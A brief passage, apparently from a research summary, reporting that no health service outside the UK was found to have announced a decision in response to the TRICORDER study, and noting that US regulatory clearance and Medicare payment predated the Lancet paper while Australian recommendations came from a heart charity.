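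We found no document in which a health service outside the UK announced a decision in response to TRICORDER. The American clearance and Medicare's provisional payment came before the Lancet paper. Dannii Dougherty's recommendations in Australia came from a heart charity, which does not decide what the health service buys.
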